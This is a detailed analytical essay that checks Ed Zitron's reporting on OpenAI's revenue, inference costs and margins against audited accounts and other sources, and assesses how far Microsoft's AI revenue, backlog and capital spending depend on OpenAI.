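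The numbers would fit better if the documents recorded payments about six months after OpenAI earned the revenue. The leaked payments from July 2024 to June 2025 add up to $762 million, close to the $740 million that OpenAI would have owed for calendar 2024. The $411 million for the third quarter of 2025 is about 20% of what OpenAI probably earned in the first quarter. Zitron rules out a delay in a note added to his article. He says the figures used accrual accounting, which assigns each amount to the quarter it belongs to, and that anyone who claims otherwise is misinformed. He has seen the documents and his critics have not, but if he is right, the gap in 2025 has no good public explanation.

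### Inference and the cost of revenue

The leaked costs don't match the audited accounts either. In the leaked figures, OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on inference in 2024, $1.1 billion more than its entire cost of revenue that year, $2.65 billion. Inference on Azure cost $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025, but Microsoft's charges under cost of revenue were $6.05 billion for the full year. If fourth-quarter spending only matched the third quarter's, inference cost $12.3 billion for the year, about twice those charges.

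The revenue share probably makes the mismatch worse. OpenAI would have owed Microsoft 20% of its $13.07 billion in revenue for 2025, or about $2.6 billion. That is far too much to fit in Microsoft's marketing or administrative charges, and it would be odd to count it as research. If OpenAI put it under cost of revenue, only about $3.4 billion of Microsoft's charge in that category was left for inference. The 2026 deal will save OpenAI $97 billion in revenue-share payments through 2030, according to The Information.

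The most likely explanation is that OpenAI counted a lot of inference as research. Its researchers constantly run models to test them and to generate training data. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from those that score well, so much of the computing in a training run is inference. This work could appear as inference on a cloud bill and as research in OpenAI's accounts. Microsoft's total of $17.2 billion could include $12.3 billion of inference, but only if inference made up more than half of the research charge.

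In June Zitron wrote that the research charge "most likely refers to the cost of training" OpenAI's models. If the whole charge was for training, only $6.6 billion of Microsoft's bill was left for everything else, which is less than his figure for nine months of inference. Both leaks can then be right only if some computing was counted as inference in one set of documents and as training in the other. In that case, the leaked inference figure isn't the cost of serving customers, so it can't show that serving them costs more than they pay.

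A reader commenting on the newsletter Obsolete suspects that OpenAI also counted some inference, such as free trials for businesses, as marketing. But Microsoft's whole marketing charge was $527 million, far too little to close the gap. The November documents may instead have valued computing at a higher price than OpenAI paid, which would mean that inference was cheaper than Zitron thought. There is no direct evidence of that, and Zitron describes the figures as spending.

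Zitron's claim would still hold if OpenAI had wrongly booked the cost of serving customers as research. But OpenAI's revenue exceeded its cost of revenue by $5.6 billion in 2025. To erase that surplus, more than half of Microsoft's research charge would have to be misclassified, an error of the size auditors are meant to catch.

### Does inference consume OpenAI's revenue?

In his November article, Zitron wrote that even if the higher reported revenues were correct, OpenAI's inference spending "consumes them". On a podcast that month, he said that inference alone cost OpenAI two or three times its revenue.

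Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* quotes the podcast and compares it with the audited accounts. Cost of revenue was 72% of revenue in 2024 and 57% in 2025, so gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) was 28% and then 43%. A company that makes money on each customer can eventually pay for its research by growing, while one that loses money on each customer loses more as it grows.

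Obsolete's claim that this is definitive proof that ChatGPT earns far more than it costs to serve is too strong, because nobody knows how OpenAI sorted its computing costs and other reported margins differ. Muppidi's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* reports that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, whereas the audited accounts imply a rise. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast* describes the 33% as an adjusted figure, so OpenAI evidently calculates it differently. A 33% margin on revenue of $13.07 billion implies direct costs of about $8.8 billion, $1.3 billion more than the accounts show. The research firm Sacra puts inference costs at $8.4 billion for 2025, which is more than the audited cost of revenue but less than Zitron's documents show for nine months.

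By all these figures, OpenAI still earned more than it spent on inference. An outside estimate in Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* also supports this, with a gross margin of about 30% for GPT-5 and a likely range of 25% to 45%. The most favorable figure is OpenAI's own "compute margin", which had reached 70% by October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years*. It counts only the cost of running models for paying users, so it excludes most ChatGPT users, who pay nothing.

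So Zitron was probably wrong that inference uses up OpenAI's revenue, and almost certainly wrong that it costs two or three times that revenue. He reached the higher ratio by dividing a large inference figure, which may include research, by a revenue figure that was much too low.

Zitron was right that OpenAI spends more on computing than it earns. It can't simply drop research, because it has to keep training models to hold its customers. Obsolete accepts that the company may never become profitable. In 2025 OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, down from $3.37 in 2024, but some of its revenue growth was expensive, since sales and marketing costs rose fivefold.

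### Credits and cash

TechCrunch's source also said OpenAI paid for much of its training with Azure credits but for inference mostly in cash, according to The Decoder. The credits are money Microsoft has already invested, while the cash has to come from OpenAI's customers or new investors. If the split is right, a high inference bill is more urgent than an equally high training bill.

The split also helps explain why OpenAI lost much less in cash than its $20.9 billion operating loss. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI's 2025 loss was $8 billion without non-cash expenses, including staff pay in shares and Microsoft's computing credits. The newspaper doesn't give a separate figure for the credits.

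Microsoft's credits can't have covered everything. Microsoft had supplied $11.6 billion by September 2025, some of it in cash, and it charged OpenAI $10.59 billion for research in 2025 alone. OpenAI had also spent heavily on research in earlier years, so it must have paid cash for a good part of its recent training or owed Microsoft for it. Only $1.4 billion of Microsoft's commitment remained. Unless Microsoft invests more, OpenAI will have to pay cash for nearly all of the $250 billion of Azure services it has promised to buy.

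### The $13 billion forecast

Zitron's worst error in this episode was his forecast of OpenAI's revenue. Altman had said that OpenAI would make "well more" than $13 billion in 2025. Zitron questioned this in *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, shortly before the first leak, but he estimated from other outlets' reporting that the company had made around $8 billion by the end of September. That was a good estimate, and it meant OpenAI needed another $5 billion in the last quarter to reach $13 billion, about what a company approaching $2 billion a month would earn.

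He then gave it up for the $4.33 billion implied by the leaked payments. In the November article he wrote that he could not "see a path" to $13 billion. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* (2026), a post on the blog Pixel Envy, recounts that in April 2026 he still called that figure very unlikely, because OpenAI would have needed to make $8 billion in a single quarter. Two days later he accused every other outlet of massively overstating OpenAI's sales, which he put at "a mere $2.27 billion" for the first half of 2025, without his earlier qualifier "at least".

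In June, Zitron's leak showed that OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion, $70 million above the $13 billion target. Zitron's earlier forecast was therefore wrong, and so was Altman's "well more". The article with the audited figures doesn't mention the forecast.

*Credit Where Credit Is Due* praises the scoop and criticizes news outlets that credited only the Financial Times, but it accuses Zitron of building a false story out of numbers he had misread. It wrongly describes OpenAI's operating loss as shrinking. The loss more than doubled in 2025 and shrank only relative to revenue.

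Zitron had good reason to publish the November documents, and he openly said he couldn't reconcile them with other reports. But his calculation of OpenAI's revenue disagreed with several independent accounts, most likely because the calculation was wrong. He had already described the payments from Microsoft that might be distorting it.

In June Zitron promised a more detailed report on the audited documents within a month. He doesn't seem to have published it, unless it came out in the five weeks after that promise. No such report appears among the headlines on his site from 22 July to 1 September 2026, and the recent work he listed in November, in *Running Dry*, covered subjects such as AI debt, Nvidia and Oracle.

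OpenAI could answer most of these questions. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company filed confidentially for a public share offering in June 2026. This lets the US regulator examine its accounts before investors see them. *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) quotes the company's warning that going public "may be a while", and no public version of the filing seems to have appeared since. When one does, its notes should show how OpenAI records the revenue share and what the $303 million from Microsoft was for. They may also show how much of its inference OpenAI counts as research.

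## How far does Microsoft's AI business depend on OpenAI?

Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025. Zitron has argued since mid-2025 that OpenAI's payments make up most of what Microsoft calls its AI business. He has since argued that Microsoft has little else to show for its data centers.

Zitron's first figures, cited in June 2025, came from The Information, which projected that Microsoft would take in $13 billion from AI that year, $10 billion of it from OpenAI. For 2024, the figures were $4.7 billion in total and $2.7 billion from OpenAI.

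By May 2026 Zitron had his own estimate, that OpenAI's inference spending equalled 71% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the quarter to March 2025. Microsoft had just announced that its AI business had passed a run rate of $37 billion a year, as Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) reported. (A run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue multiplied up to a full year.) That was 123% more than a year earlier, so Zitron worked back to AI revenue of about $4.1 billion for the 2025 quarter and divided OpenAI's inference spending of $2.947 billion by it, in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta to spend $1 trillion in 2027 on AI* (2026). But in his own leaked table, $2.947 billion is the spending for the following quarter. The right number is $2.075 billion, which gives 50%.

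Later that month, Zitron (2026) also reported, in *AI Is Too Expensive*, that Microsoft's total AI revenue for the nine months to March 2025 was $8.9 billion, 51% of it from OpenAI's inference. He estimated $17.9 billion for the full fiscal year, which would mean that Microsoft's AI revenue in the last quarter was about as much as in the previous three combined. But his stated assumption that Microsoft's other AI services grew 10% a quarter gives about $13.6 billion for the year.

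### The $24.1 billion disclosure

Microsoft first published its revenue from OpenAI in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming*. It recorded $24.1 billion in the fiscal year to June 2026. That revenue covers computing power, model development costs and the revenue share, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent*. At the end of June, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, about three months' worth.

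Microsoft doesn't publish its AI revenue for a full year, so outsiders have to estimate OpenAI's share of it. In *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI Revenue*, Zitron quotes Bloomberg's method, which assumed that the AI business kept growing at 123% a year. That would put its revenue for the fiscal year at roughly $34 billion. OpenAI's $24.1 billion is about 70% of that.

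Bloomberg's total is easy to reproduce. If $37 billion is the March quarter's revenue multiplied by four, that quarter brought in $9.25 billion. Growth of 123% a year is about 22% a quarter, so the four quarters add up to $34.3 billion. If Microsoft instead multiplied March's revenue alone by 12, the year comes to about $32 billion and OpenAI's share rises to 75%.

| Period | Microsoft's AI revenue ($ billion) | From OpenAI ($ billion) | OpenAI's share | Basis |
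|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 57% | The Information |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | 8.9 | 4.5 (inference only) | 51% | Zitron's documents |
| 2025 | 13 | 10 | 77% | Projection in The Information |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | about 34 | 24.1 | about 70% | Microsoft's filing, Bloomberg's estimate |

The rows come from different sources and don't fully agree. Zitron's documents show $3.77 billion of inference spending in 2024, more than The Information's figure for everything OpenAI paid that year.

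Still, it is safe to say that OpenAI provides more than half. If its share were lower, Microsoft's AI revenue for the year would have exceeded $48 billion, far above the $37 billion run rate it cited in the spring. The 70% figure is less certain. Microsoft hasn't defined what counts as AI revenue, and OpenAI also rents ordinary processors from it, so some of the $24.1 billion may fall outside the AI total. Zitron thinks the share could be "far, far more" than 70%, but a 90% share would mean total AI revenue of only $27 billion, which is hard to reconcile with that run rate.

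Zitron was therefore right about the main point, and made it a year before Microsoft disclosed the number. But he also concluded that Microsoft's AI plans had "failed to create any significant revenue growth". If the total was $34 billion, Microsoft's AI revenue from customers other than OpenAI grew quickly, from $2 billion in 2024 to about $10 billion, though that is still a small return on its spending.

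Some of that $10 billion also depends on OpenAI, because Microsoft earns it by selling OpenAI's models or products built on them. On the October 2026 earnings call, Nadella said that advances in OpenAI's models had directly helped Azure's sales the previous quarter (*Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Microsoft also offers models from Anthropic and others, and is training its own.

### The backlog

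OpenAI also accounts for a large share of Microsoft's future business. In January 2026 Microsoft reported a commercial backlog (contracted revenue it hasn't yet earned) of $625 billion and said about 45% of it was from OpenAI. Tunguz (2026), in *$281b From One Customer*, calculates that share as $281 billion. Most of that was the $250 billion of Azure services that OpenAI had promised in October 2025 to buy.

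Zitron points out in *The Hater's Guide To Microsoft* that the part of this backlog due within a year shrank slightly over three months, even though the total grew by more than $200 billion. In September 2025 Microsoft expected to earn 40% of its $398 billion backlog, or $159 billion, within 12 months. Three months later it expected to earn 25% of $625 billion, or $156 billion, within 12 months.

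The drop itself is not meaningful, because half a percentage point of $625 billion is about $3 billion, so rounding could produce it, and the earlier total includes some consumer business that the later one leaves out. But Zitron was right that the near-term part hadn't grown, since OpenAI's promise was mostly for later years. This was useful to point out when the headline number had more than doubled in a year.

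Zitron went too far in concluding that Microsoft's revenue "is stagnating". One flat quarter can't show that, and his own list of earlier quarters suggests growth. The part of Microsoft's backlog due within a year was $122 billion in December 2024 and grew 28% by December 2025. By June 2026 it was about $203 billion, or 30% of a $678 billion backlog. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in remarks the company published that it had risen 37% in a year.

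In the same newsletter, Zitron wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could afford "even $20 billion of annual cloud spend". But OpenAI was already spending on that scale. It ran up $24.1 billion with Microsoft alone in the fiscal year he was writing in, though part of that was revenue share and a quarter of the total was still unpaid in June. OpenAI also relies on investors to cover its losses.

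Other customers have also added to the backlog. Excluding OpenAI, it grew 25% in the year to June 2026, against 84% with OpenAI included. The total backlog rose by $51 billion between March and June, and Hood said all of that came from customers other than the companies building the most advanced models. Microsoft has not updated the 45% figure, but going by its growth figures, OpenAI still accounted for at least $218 billion in June, about a third of the total. The backlog fell slightly to $677 billion in the September quarter, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results.

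### Was the cloud business stalling?

*The Hater's Guide To Microsoft* argues that Microsoft used OpenAI's spending to hide a collapse in growth at Intelligent Cloud, the division that then contained Azure. Zitron assumed the division would bring in about $30 billion a quarter, or $120 billion for the fiscal year, up from $106 billion the year before. He called this an 8.8% increase, but it is 13%.

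The assumption was also too low. The division had just reported revenue of $32.9 billion for one quarter, and four quarters at that level would be 24% more than the previous year's total. Growth then sped up, and revenue reached $39.3 billion in the June quarter, up 32% from a year earlier.

Zitron also claimed that Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud division had not grown in two and a half years. The claim seems to come from a change in Microsoft's reporting. Microsoft first reported the division's fiscal 2024 revenue as $105 billion, then moved some products to other divisions and revised the figure to $87.4 billion. The $106 billion for fiscal 2025 looks flat against the original figure, but it is 21% higher than the revised one, which is the like-for-like comparison. Zitron describes the revision in a note and says he can't work out what moved, but he doesn't withdraw the claim.

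Zitron's argument about OpenAI's part in that growth is better, and later figures support it. He told Windows Central, in *Decrepit, disconnected, and directionless*, that OpenAI's spending had "buoyed Azure's revenues". *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's filing that its revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026. OpenAI's accounts show that Microsoft charged it an average of $4.3 billion a quarter in 2025. If that is a fair guide to the same quarter a year earlier, OpenAI's payments grew by nearly $6 billion while Azure's revenue grew by about $10.8 billion, so OpenAI may have supplied about half of Azure's growth. Without OpenAI's payments in either quarter, Azure's growth would have been lower but would not have collapsed, at a little under 30% instead of 48%. This is a rough estimate, since Microsoft may not count all of OpenAI's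 payments as Azure revenue.

### Hundreds of billions for one client?

After the July disclosure, Zitron wrote that Microsoft had spent $270 billion in capital expenditure "to prop up a single client". His totals are hard to follow, because he also gives $261.3 billion since the start of 2022 in the same article, but in May he had counted $293.8 billion from July 2022 to March 2026. Adding the $41 billion that Microsoft reported for the June quarter brings the May total to about $335 billion.

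Whichever total is right, it covers everything Microsoft builds and buys, including spending from before ChatGPT existed. Much of it goes on graphics chips and ordinary processors, which Hood said in July customers were using for both AI and other work. In the June quarter it also included $5.6 billion in leases, mostly for large data center sites. Azure was already a $75 billion business in fiscal 2025 and would have needed new servers even without OpenAI. Microsoft's own AI products need them too. Its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, had more than 30 million paid seats by July 2026. At the full price of $30 a month per seat, those would bring in almost $11 billion a year, but many customers pay less.

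Hood also said that nearly 90% of Microsoft's $214 billion in cloud revenue that year came from customers other than the leading AI labs. This fits the filing, since OpenAI's $24.1 billion is 11% of the total. But it is weaker evidence against Zitron than it looks, because Microsoft's cloud revenue includes Office subscriptions, which need far less hardware per dollar of revenue than training a large model. OpenAI's share of the spending is therefore probably well above 11%.

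The best public evidence on that share comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued over its conversion into a for-profit company. In May 2026 Michael Wetter, who works on corporate deals at Microsoft, testified that Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI would be "upwards of $100 billion" by the end of June, GeekWire reported. That included the $13 billion investment commitment, the infrastructure and the cost of hosting OpenAI's work.

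In *AI Is Too Expensive*, Zitron subtracts the $13 billion and treats the remaining $87 billion as money spent on building OpenAI's infrastructure. He divides that by $293.8 billion of capital expenditure and concludes that OpenAI accounted for about 30% of Microsoft's total. But the $87 billion includes hosting, which involves running costs such as electricity and maintenance that are not capital expenditure. Wetter's total also runs to June, while Zitron's capital expenditure figure stops in March. Adding the June quarter lowers the share to 26%, and removing the running costs would lower it further. Wetter's total is a minimum ("upwards of"), however, and a higher total would raise the share by an unknown amount.

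Zitron supports his figure with a second estimate. OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which at $42 million a megawatt would have cost about $80 billion to build. But some of that capacity came from Oracle and CoreWeave, so Microsoft hadn't paid for all of it.

By Zitron's own calculation, about a quarter of Microsoft's capital expenditure goes to serving OpenAI. That is an extraordinary amount to spend on one customer, but it leaves three quarters for everything else, which contradicts his claim about a single client. He also says OpenAI uses the "vast majority" of Microsoft's operational capacity, citing people familiar with Azure. In the passage that beSpacific reproduces, he makes the narrower claim that OpenAI uses more than 80% of Microsoft's AI chips. That is more believable, but nobody outside Microsoft can check it.

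### What Microsoft earns from it

Microsoft's $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI is a poor guide to its profit, because OpenAI gets a discount. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI paid lower rates for servers than other customers did. Suppose Microsoft normally charges $100 for computing that costs it $50 to supply. At a 30% discount it still makes $20, but at the 75% discount that Zitron has cited, it loses $25. Nobody has published the current rate, and Prior (2026) points out in *Microsoft Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft doesn't disclose its margin on OpenAI's business.

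Nadella testified at the trial that Microsoft gave OpenAI discounts early on and expected publicity in return, according to Quartz (2026). The American Bazaar reports that he said Microsoft lost $15 million as a result. That is tiny compared with OpenAI's current bills, so we can't infer from it whether the business makes money now.

The revenue share, by contrast, costs Microsoft almost nothing to collect. OpenAI's reported sales suggest the share was worth at least $4 billion in fiscal 2026, if Microsoft booked the full 20%. The discount therefore applies to perhaps $20 billion of the $24.1 billion.

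Microsoft's margins have slipped as its AI business has grown. Its gross margin on cloud services was 71% in the quarter to September 2024, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*, and 66% two years later. Microsoft attributes the fall to Azure's growing share of its sales and, until recently, also cited its investment in AI. Outsiders can't tell how much of the fall is due to OpenAI.

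Wetter also testified that Microsoft had earned about $9.5 billion in direct revenue from the partnership by March 2025. That figure leaves out the 15 months when OpenAI paid the most. Including them brings revenue to about $37 billion, which is fairer to compare with the $100 billion in spending. Microsoft also still has the servers and a stake in OpenAI that was worth roughly $135 billion in October 2025, so the remaining gap isn't a loss. But it does mean that Microsoft needs OpenAI or someone else to keep renting those servers for years.

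OpenAI matters much less to Microsoft as a whole than to its AI business. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2026 was $331.8 billion, so OpenAI's share was 7.3%. That share is rising quickly. The $10 billion from OpenAI in the September quarter was about 11% of revenue, more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. Without OpenAI, Microsoft's revenue would have grown by about 12% instead of 19%, based on the same rough estimate of what OpenAI paid a year earlier.
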